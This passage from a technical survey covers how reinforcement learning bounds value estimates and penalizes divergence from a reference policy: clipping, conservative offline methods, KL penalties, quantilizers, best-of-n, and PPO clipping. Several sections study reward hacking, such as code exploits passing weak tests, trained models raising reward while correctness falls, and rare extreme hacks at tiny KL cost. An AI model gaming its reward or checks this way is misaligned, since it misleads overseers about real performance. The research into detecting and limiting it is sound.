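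They show with an example why the target network is not enough. Action 1 always leads to situation 1, and action 2 always leads to situation 2. A single weight θ sets all four estimates:

| Situation | Action | Reward | Estimate | True value (γ = 0.9) | Final estimate with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | θ | 35.2 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2θ | 38 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2θ | 36.2 | 24.6 |
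| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4θ | 40 | 40 |

Without truncation, each round replaces a positive θ with 1 + 1.2γθ, which is 1 + 1.08θ for γ = 0.9. Starting from θ = 0, the estimate for the best action reaches about 110,000 after 100 rounds. The largest reward is 4, so the natural cap is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. With truncation at 40, θ settles at about 12.3. Three of the four estimates are then far too low, but action 2 has the higher estimate in both situations, and choosing it in both is the best policy.

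The reason for the divergence is that each round does two things. Computing the targets shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, but fitting them with too few parameters can add a new error of any size. Truncation limits the error that each fit can add. The theorem bounds the expected largest error after T rounds by

γᵀ · (initial error) + (error from finite training within each round) + E_approx/(1 − γ).

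More rounds shrink the first term, and longer training with smaller steps shrinks the second. Neither reduces the third term, which depends on E_approx, the worst error that a single fit can make, even with unlimited data, when the previous estimates are in range. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies E_approx by 100, so for rewards between 0 and 1, an E_approx of 1 allows an error as large as the whole range of true values.

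The theorem assumes that estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, which excludes deep networks. The policy that collects the data must also have a positive chance of choosing every action and keep returning to every situation. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions, and some held only for very small discount factors.

### Tighter limits

The natural limits allow for rewards that continue forever. If a task ends after at most h more steps and rewards are at most 1, the largest possible return is (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ). With ten steps left and γ = 0.99, this is 9.6 instead of 100. Kolomeytsev clips each estimate to a limit of this kind, based on the number of steps remaining.

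Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, derive limits from the estimates themselves. (Soft Q-learning is a variant that also penalizes departures from a reference policy.) For each situation and action, let Δ be the target minus the current estimate. If Δ is never above some maximum, all the corrections still to come, added up with discounting, cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ. This gives

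Q*(s, a) ≤ r + γ(V(s′) + max Δ/(1 − γ)),

where Q* is the true best value and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, averaged over the possible next situations if there are several. Replacing the maximum of Δ with the minimum gives a lower limit. Take a reward of 1, a next value of 6 and γ = 0.9, with Δ between −0.1 and 0.2 everywhere. The true value must then lie between 5.5 and 8.2, while the natural limits for rewards between 0 and 1 give only 0 to 10.

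Clipping to any valid limits leaves the final answer unchanged, because the true values are never outside them. These tighter limits sped up learning more than the natural limits did in small random mazes, but the gains were less consistent with neural networks. It isn't possible to check every situation with a network, so Adamczyk and colleagues took the largest and smallest Δ from a batch of examples. Limits computed this way can exclude the true value. Inexact limits also caused errors in the mazes when the system had to learn the rules of movement from samples, because repeatedly tightening them made the estimates collapse to wrong values.

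### Smaller estimates and smaller updates

Two other common rules don't use a fixed range. TD3, a method for continuous control that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two value networks, called critics, and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

If an action is worth 10 and each critic is independently off by +2 or −2, the smaller estimate averages 9. This downward bias offsets the upward bias from choosing actions with high estimates. But both critics learn from the same target, so they can easily both estimate 500, and then the target uses 500. Hiraoka's learner also used the smaller of its critics' estimates. With clipped targets, switching to the average and dropping a bonus for randomness at the same time made almost no difference to performance.

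PPO has an optional clip on value updates, like its better-known clip on probability ratios. It is meant to limit how far an estimate moves in one round of training, not how large it can be. The loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new estimate and one for the new estimate clipped to within, say, 0.2 of the old one. If the old estimate was 5 and the observed return is 10, that training example stops pushing the estimate up once it reaches 5.2. At that pace, the estimate takes 25 rounds to reach 10. The right setting depends on the scale of the rewards, since a change of 0.2 is large for returns near 1 and tiny for returns in the thousands.

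In 2020, Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks to compare design choices, including whether to clip value updates. They found that clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and they advised against it.

### From estimates to behavior

A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate depends only on how the estimates compare. Adding 50 to all of them does not change the choice, but an error of 0.1 in one of them can if the top two are close. A limit on the size of the estimates is therefore little help in predicting what the system will do.

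The standard link between value estimates and performance is a bound on policy loss, which is how much return a policy gives up compared with the best one. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier guarantee that small errors in the estimates cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance. In the form given in *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), if every situation's estimated value is within ε of its true value, the policy loss is at most

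2γε/(1 − γ).

The policy scores each action by adding its reward to γ times the estimated value of what follows, so each score is off by at most γε. In the worst case, the best action scores γε too low and another scores γε too high, so choosing the wrong action can lose at most 2γε at that step. If the policy loses that much at every step, the discounted losses sum to 2γε/(1 − γ).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. If we know only that the estimates lie between 0 and 100, ε could be 100, which makes the bound 19,800. But no policy can lose more than 100, so the cap on its own guarantees nothing about performance. The bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.5. In general, ε must be below 1/(2γ), roughly half the maximum reward for a single step, however long the task. The bound is probably loose, as *Upper bounds on policy loss* notes, but a tighter one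 would still need some measure of the estimates' accuracy.

*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) uses such a measure. In soft Q-learning, if a policy's exact value is known, one more update shows how much a single step of replanning could improve the policy. If that improvement is at most 0.01 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the policy's value is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 below that of the best policy. In large problems, though, a policy's exact value is rarely known.

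Like a ceiling on rewards, a cap on estimates can create ties, which can make behavior worse. Suppose three actions are worth 45, 50 and 55, and their estimates are 900, 1,000 and 1,100. The estimates are far too high, but the policy still picks the best action. A cap of 100 makes all three estimates equal, so the policy chooses by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first action in the list.

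Clipping only the training target can cause the same problem one step earlier. In the following example, γ is 0.99, and the estimates for both next situations are 15 times too high.

| Action | Reward now | True value of next situation | Estimate | Target without cap | Target with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 300 | 298 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 1,200 | 1,188 | 99 |

Action B is really worth 79.2 and action A 20.8. Without the cap, the system learns to prefer B. The cap gives both next situations the same estimate, so the system compares only the immediate rewards and learns to prefer A. A cap is therefore most useful when only a few estimates are out of range, because the system becomes short-sighted if most are at the cap.

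Other errors remain even when clipping works as intended. Kolomeytsev's bound on policy loss, for a method that clips all its estimates, still depends on six of them, including errors from how well the network fits its targets, how it reuses old data and how much it explores.

### Deliberately low estimates

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. This suits fields such as healthcare, where experiments are risky, but it makes overestimation harder to correct. A system that can act will eventually try an overrated action and lower its estimate when the result is worse than predicted. An offline system can keep an estimate of 100 indefinitely for an action that never appears in its data, and a cap at 100 will not lower it.

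Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers such estimates with a penalty. It adds to the training loss

α · (average estimate for the policy's actions − average estimate for the recorded actions).

If the policy favors an unrecorded action estimated at 70 over a recorded one estimated at 40, the penalty is 30α, where the coefficient α sets how pessimistic the system is. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the first estimate or raising the second, but the recorded rewards constrain the second.

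*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines this penalty with targets that use several consecutive recorded rewards. The final policy is a mixture of the recorded behavior and a learned policy. Kim and Oh prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of this mixture is at or below its true value in every recorded situation. With finite data, the result holds with high probability.

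A lower bound of this kind supports a claim about performance. If a policy's estimated value is 60 and the estimate is a proven lower bound, the policy will earn at least 60 on average. With only an upper cap of 100, it could earn anything from 0 to 100. Kim and Oh also prove that the mixture with the highest estimated value does at least as well as the behavior that produced the data. Both results concern the reward used in training, so they would also hold for a policy that earned its points by reward hacking.

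The lower bound also has to be high enough to be useful. R_min/(1 − γ) is a valid lower bound for every policy, so it can't distinguish between them. A larger α makes the estimates safer but can also make them too low to identify good actions, and CQL's results are very sensitive to α. Kim and Oh's method performed well over a wider range of α.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts where each unrecorded action would lead. If the predicted situation is unlike the data, or worse than the one the best recorded action would reach, training pushes the action's estimate toward the natural minimum, R_min/(1 − γ). Otherwise the action can receive a bonus. The table gives average scores on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where 100 is about expert level.

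| Source | Tasks | CQL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Oh | 15 walking and running datasets | 67.3 | 83.5 |
| Kim and Oh | 6 maze datasets | 50.6 | 66.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 walking and running datasets | 77.6 | 93.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 datasets of a robot hand turning a pen | 31.2 | 83.6 |

CQL did better than Kim and Oh's method on one of the maze datasets, scoring 84.0 to 68.6. Being selective also mattered less than the table might suggest. When Wang and colleagues penalized all the unfamiliar actions they detected, their average on the nine walking and running datasets fell only from 93.2 to 91.6, still far above CQL. Their selective version relies on a learned model to predict where each action leads, and they list that model's accuracy as a limitation.

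No rule for adjusting estimates can make up for missing data. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) surveys what offline learning requires when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the number of steps is fixed, so every true value is bounded. Some of these tasks need impractically large amounts of data with any algorithm, even when the features can represent every policy's value exactly and the data cover all of those features. With such features, learning becomes feasible if the data cover everything any policy might reach and consist of complete runs instead of isolated steps.

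## Penalizing divergence from a reference policy

Pessimistic value estimates discourage a system from taking actions that its data do not cover. Language model training often pursues a similar aim by directly penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea comes from optimal control, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019. Without the penalty, the objective depends only on the reward, so training can erase abilities that the reward does not measure.

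### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a trained policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀ is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum covers every possible output y. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the outputs that the trained policy produces. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only if the two policies are identical.

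The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In the example, KL(π₀‖π) is 0.51. If the trained policy drops the second answer, KL(π‖π₀) is log 2, or 0.69, but KL(π₀‖π) is infinite. Language model training normally penalizes KL(π‖π₀), known as the reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilize this kind of training, points out that the reverse KL penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy but not the loss of outputs that the reference policy would give. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcut answers with little penalty. If it always gives an answer that had a 10 percent chance under the reference policy, the reverse KL is 2.3 nats, regardless of which other answers it stops giving.

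The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Training software cannot sum over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. A common estimate for each token is u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one.

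*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier DeepSeek model, describes a flaw in this estimate. The samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, and the current version may be much less likely to produce some of them. If a token has probability 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.0001 now, the estimate pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999. To correct this, DeepSeek's developers multiply the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. If the token's probability when sampled was also 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.007. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists the settings that common training libraries need for an unbiased gradient.

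### The penalized optimum

With a penalty coefficient β, training maximizes

E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where R(y) is the reward for output y and E_π is the average over the trained policy's outputs. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward and GRPO adds it to the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

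π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(R(y)/β) over the reference policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that nothing does better. For any policy π,

β · log Z − (E_π[R] − β · KL(π‖π₀)) = β · KL(π‖π*).

The right side is never negative, so no policy's objective can exceed β · log Z, and only π* reaches it.

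If every reward lies between 0 and B, the formula also limits how much any one output can gain. The factor exp(R(y)/β) is at most exp(B/β). Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1 too. Hence

π*(y)/π₀(y) ≤ exp(B/β).

No output becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The formula gives this cap only if the reward is bounded. The table uses B = 1. Its last column is for an answer that had a one in a million chance under the reference policy and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0.

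| β | Largest possible ratio | New probability of the one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 99.999% |

Many published coefficients are at or below the bottom of this range. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a coefficient of 0.005, for which the largest ratio would be about 10⁸⁷ with rewards between 0 and 1. Capping the ratio at 10 would require β = 0.43. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can weaken the penalty without anyone changing the coefficient. If one sampled answer in a hundred earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division makes the reward ten times larger relative to the penalty.

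The formula also implies that two outputs with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other for every β above 0, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes. Suppose a model is trained to write code that passes a set of tests. Before training, 9 percent of its programs are correct, 1 percent hack the reward by exploiting a gap in the tests, and the rest fail. Correct programs and exploits earn the same reward, so at the optimum their ratio is still 9 to 1, and exploits never exceed 10 percent of programs, however weak the penalty is.

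The share of exploits among passing programs can still rise when it is measured across several prompts. Suppose that on an easy prompt 80 percent of programs are correct and none are exploits, while on a hard prompt 1 percent are correct and 1 percent are exploits. Exploits make up about 1 percent of the programs that pass. As β approaches 0, every program passes, and half of those for the hard prompt are exploits. Exploits' share of all passing programs rises to 25 percent, although the ratio of exploits to correct programs has not changed on either prompt.

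The ratio cap and the fixed odds hold at the optimum, which training may not reach. A network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that favors correct answers over failures may also favor exploits over correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze this effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check such as a set of tests supplies the reward. They add that exploits contribute to the updates in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share can reinforce itself. In their language model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell.

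Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what any correction can guarantee if it uses only the check's verdicts. Swapping the correct and incorrect answers among those the check accepts would leave the training record unchanged, so a correction that made exploits rarer in the original case would make correct answers rarer in the swapped one. The limit also applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the reward.

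If training stops with the objective 0.1 below the maximum, then by the identity above the policy is 1 nat from π* when β = 0.1. A weaker guarantee applies even if training does not reach the optimum. If the trained policy's penalized objective is at least as high as the reference policy's, then β · KL(π‖π₀) cannot exceed the gain in average reward, which is at most B. The divergence is then at most B/β, or 10 nats for B = 1 and β = 0.1.

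### Rare events

A limit of 10 nats, or even 1 nat, is weak protection against rare events. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. It states that sorting outputs into categories cannot increase the KL divergence between two policies. Suppose an event, such as writing working malware, has probability p₀ under the reference policy and p under the trained one. With just two categories, the event and everything else, the inequality becomes

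p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

The full divergence equals the left side plus the average divergence within the two categories, which cannot be negative. The two sides are equal when a policy changes the event's overall probability but keeps the odds within each category the same. The inequality therefore gives the highest probability that a KL budget allows.

For p₀ = 0.000001 and p = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 · log 95,000 = 1.09 and the second is −0.09. So a limit of 1 nat lets a one-in-a-million event happen about 9.5 percent of the time. A cap on the probability ratio is far stricter. If no output can become more than c times as likely, summing the probabilities of the outputs in the event shows that p is at most c · p₀.

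| Limit | Event with probability 1 in a million | Event with probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| Ratio of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference policy barely tightens the limit that a KL budget places on its probability, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Holding the one-in-a-million event to 1 in 100,000 would require a KL budget of about 0.000014 nats. Capping the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's at c also limits the KL divergence to at most log c, or 2.3 nats for a cap of 10, but a KL budget does not cap the ratio.

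KL budgets are more useful for averages. Pinsker's inequality states that the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). It follows that for any outcome f scored between 0 and M,

|E_π[f] − E_π₀[f]| ≤ M · √(KL/2).

Suppose a harm score between 0 and 1 averages 0.05 under the reference policy. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, its average can rise to at most 0.15. With 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, which the score can't exceed anyway. For the one-in-a-million event and a limit of 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows a probability of up to 71 percent, while the data-processing inequality allows only 9.5 percent.

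### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that satisfies a ratio cap exactly. It starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, a program could approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from the distribution and choosing at random among the ten best.

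The guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. An action in the top fraction has probability π₀(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0. (If several actions tie at the boundary, some of them get less than π₀(a)/q.) So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = E_π₀[c]/q.

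A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution does. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, its expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01, even if the designer does not know what the cost is. This guarantee requires the cap. If a policy made one action more than 1/q times as likely, and only that action were costly, the expected cost would be more than 1/q times as high. Among policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

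Choosing q is difficult because a large q is safer but lets in many mediocre actions. Suppose exploits make up 0.1 percent of the reference distribution and all rank at the top. They then account for 1 percent of the quantilizer's choices at q = 0.1, 10 percent at q = 0.01, and 100 percent at q = 0.001. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

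Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. With two independent choices at q = 0.125, each action can become up to 8 times as likely, so a particular pair can become up to 64 times as likely. Choosing both actions together at q = 0.125 would keep the limit for the pair at 8. Taylor gives an extreme example in which a trading system buys or sells one share each minute, and another computer records a million of these decisions as bits and runs them as a program. Each decision may be only twice as likely as under a random choice, but the whole sequence, which could encode a dangerous AI, may be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

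Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions carry large risks offset by equally large benefits. The quantilizer may multiply the risks and lose the benefits, since its utility function might not include either.

MIRI presents quantilizers as a formal version of satisficing that may avoid Armstrong's objection that a satisficer could turn itself into a maximizer. If people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer, the same 1/q rule implies that a quantilizer based on their actions will rarely do so either. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer still has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

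### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a widely used method with a similar guarantee. The system draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a given answer only if the answer appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore caps the probability ratio at n, however flawed the reward function is.

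*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that implies the same cap. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. This is at most n(F − F⁻), which is n times y's original probability.

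Beirami and colleagues also show that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers had often treated it as the exact value. If the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, for instance, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula keeps growing with n. The bound is close to the actual divergence when no single answer is likely, as with long texts.

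For n = 10, the formula gives 1.4 nats. With that figure alone, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy could have a probability of about 13 percent under the new one. The ratio cap limits it to at most 1 in 100,000. However, the system must generate n answers for each one it uses. Some developers instead train a new model to imitate the selected answers, but this model only approximates the best-of-n policy, so the cap does not apply to it.

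### PPO's ratio clipping

PPO's clip also limits a probability ratio, but it compares the policy with the version that generated the latest training data, not with a fixed reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that developers use a KL penalty toward the starting model to counter reward hacking, and clipping toward the current policy to keep training stable. Even if each round kept every ratio below 1.2, ten rounds could make an output about 6.2 times as likely as it was at the start.

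For each sampled action, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

Here ρ is the probability ratio, and the advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the system expected. With A = 2 and ε = 0.2, the objective is 2.2 at a ratio of 1.1 and 2.4 at every ratio from 1.2 upward. Because the objective is flat above 1.2, its gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is zero there for this sample. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, describes this as removing the incentive to raise the ratio further, but a zero gradient does not pull back a ratio that is already above 1.2.

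A ratio can leave the clip range in a single step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the clip has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. On a simulated walking task, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. The average KL divergence changed differently over training in a version of PPO that had the same clip but lacked the usual extra implementation tricks.

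*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports a similar failure on another simulated robot. With a nominal range of 0.9 to 1.1, the measured ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.48. They grew without bound as training made more passes over the same data. (The width of the range also affects how quickly a policy's entropy falls.)

Wang and colleagues prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that even if the ratio stayed in range, the KL divergence would not be bounded. Suppose training changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first action is sampled, its ratio is exactly 1, but KL(π_old‖π) is infinite because the third action now has zero probability.

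Their remedy is to make the objective slope downward outside the allowed region, which pushes the policy back. One version applies this to the ratio, and with a steep enough slope the best policy stays within the range. The version they recommend penalizes the policy when the KL divergence is too large. The performance guarantee behind it is very loose, like the classical error limit for long answers. With γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of up to 0.02 in each situation, the guarantee allows the new policy to fall short of its estimated performance by as much as 792 times the largest advantage.

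*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a rule that excludes an answer from training if its reward is below average and the current policy has become much less likely to give it, as measured by the average log ratio of its tokens. This improved stability in some cases. Like the clip, the rule controls which samples influence an update but does not limit where the policy ends up.

### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of how reward hacking varies with KL divergence come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's rating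 of the outputs, which they called the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, the curves fit these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. A proxy whose gold score peaks at 4 nats would bring no improvement at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

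Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any benefit. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for similar gains, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for another.

At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, as ending training sooner would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. The result is compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty reduced hacking, since a policy that stays closer to the reference may never pass the point where its gold score peaks.

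*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the verdicts of another language model, with penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1. The trained models showed similar reward hacking at every setting when a stronger judge evaluated them.

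### The penalty in current reasoning training

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought, and developers often train them with automatic checks. Whether developers keep the KL penalty depends mainly on how far the model has to diverge from the reference policy, how reliable the reward is, and which other abilities they want to preserve.

The case for dropping the penalty is clearest in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, removes it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it started. The system also uses a fixed rule to reward correct final answers, which is harder to hack than a learned reward model. *DeepTool* (2026), a training recipe for models that use tools while they reason, also sets the penalty's coefficient to 0. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that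 a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

Dropping the penalty can weaken abilities other than the one being trained. *APO* (2025) compared models that reason about images and text, trained with and without the penalty. Those trained without it learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at most training steps, but those trained with it consistently did better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the weaker general performance to forgetting, which eventually affected reasoning as well.

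The penalty can also keep training from breaking down. In small experiments that started from untrained models, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that with reward only at the end and no KL penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training. A KL coefficient of 0.04 prevented this. The penalty compared the policy with the version that had generated the latest data, so it limited the size of each update and not the total drift.

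The penalty is also worth keeping when rewards come from the model itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* rewards a model only for its own certainty. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse that such rewards can cause. For training on human preferences, He and colleagues found that performance improved as they weakened the penalty for diverging from the starting model. When they removed it entirely, however, the model wrote needlessly long answers, and 8 percent of them never reached the end-of-response marker.

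Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference policy during training. *ARMOR* penalizes divergence from the best model so far, because using the original model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly. Updating the reference weakens the limit on total change. At the optimum, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(R(y)/β), before rescaling. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that i rounds give the same result as one round with a coefficient of β/i. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, the cap on the ratio rises from 7.4 after one round to 22,026 after five.

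In that paper's experiments, though, lowering β did not work as well as resetting the reference. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the gradients small during training, an effect the formula for the optimum does not capture.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent reward hacking, even when outputs are checked automatically. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models to write code for countdown, a number puzzle, starting from a model trained to imitate human solutions. At every KL setting tested, more than 96 percent of the outputs were reward hacks. A method that also trained a second network to give feedback based on human demonstrations reduced this to 1 percent. The hacked programs reused many tokens and local patterns from the starting model, so their KL divergence could stay low.

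## When a small KL divergence still allows bad behavior

The hacked countdown programs show that a policy can exploit its reward while staying close to the reference policy. The KL divergence can even be close to zero if the reward contains rare, enormous errors. KL divergence is also a poor guide to behavior if the reference policy only imitates a trusted one, or if small changes to single actions lead the system into very different situations.

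### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error. How much a policy can raise the average of U at a given KL divergence depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how fast the chance of a reward above t falls as t grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

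Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. Rewards above a million then have a chance of one in a trillion. A new policy raises that chance to one in 100,000 and otherwise keeps the old proportions. This adds at least 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is

0.00001 · log(10⁷) + 0.99999 · log(0.99999) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats.

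More extreme rewards require even less KL divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a billion to one in 100 million also adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.0000002 nats.

The same trick requires a much larger KL divergence when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), making rewards above a million happen once in 100,000 answers would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because the logarithm of the probability ratio would be about a million, compared with 16 in the heavy-tailed example.

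The general proof follows the same steps. To add c to the average reward, the new policy raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t, which adds roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the original chance to the KL divergence. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

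The exact formula for the penalized optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. It divides by Z, the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's outputs, where R is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite however large β is, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

If the true utility V is light-tailed, any gain in its average shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence, and no more true utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

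The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because an answer that turns up once in a trillion samples will probably never appear during training. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, which could let true utility grow as well. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed level. A policy at that level can still raise its average reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, if it also hacks less often or accepts lower quality in its other answers. Once the average reward is large, accepting lower quality reduces the reward much less.

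### Light tails and independent errors

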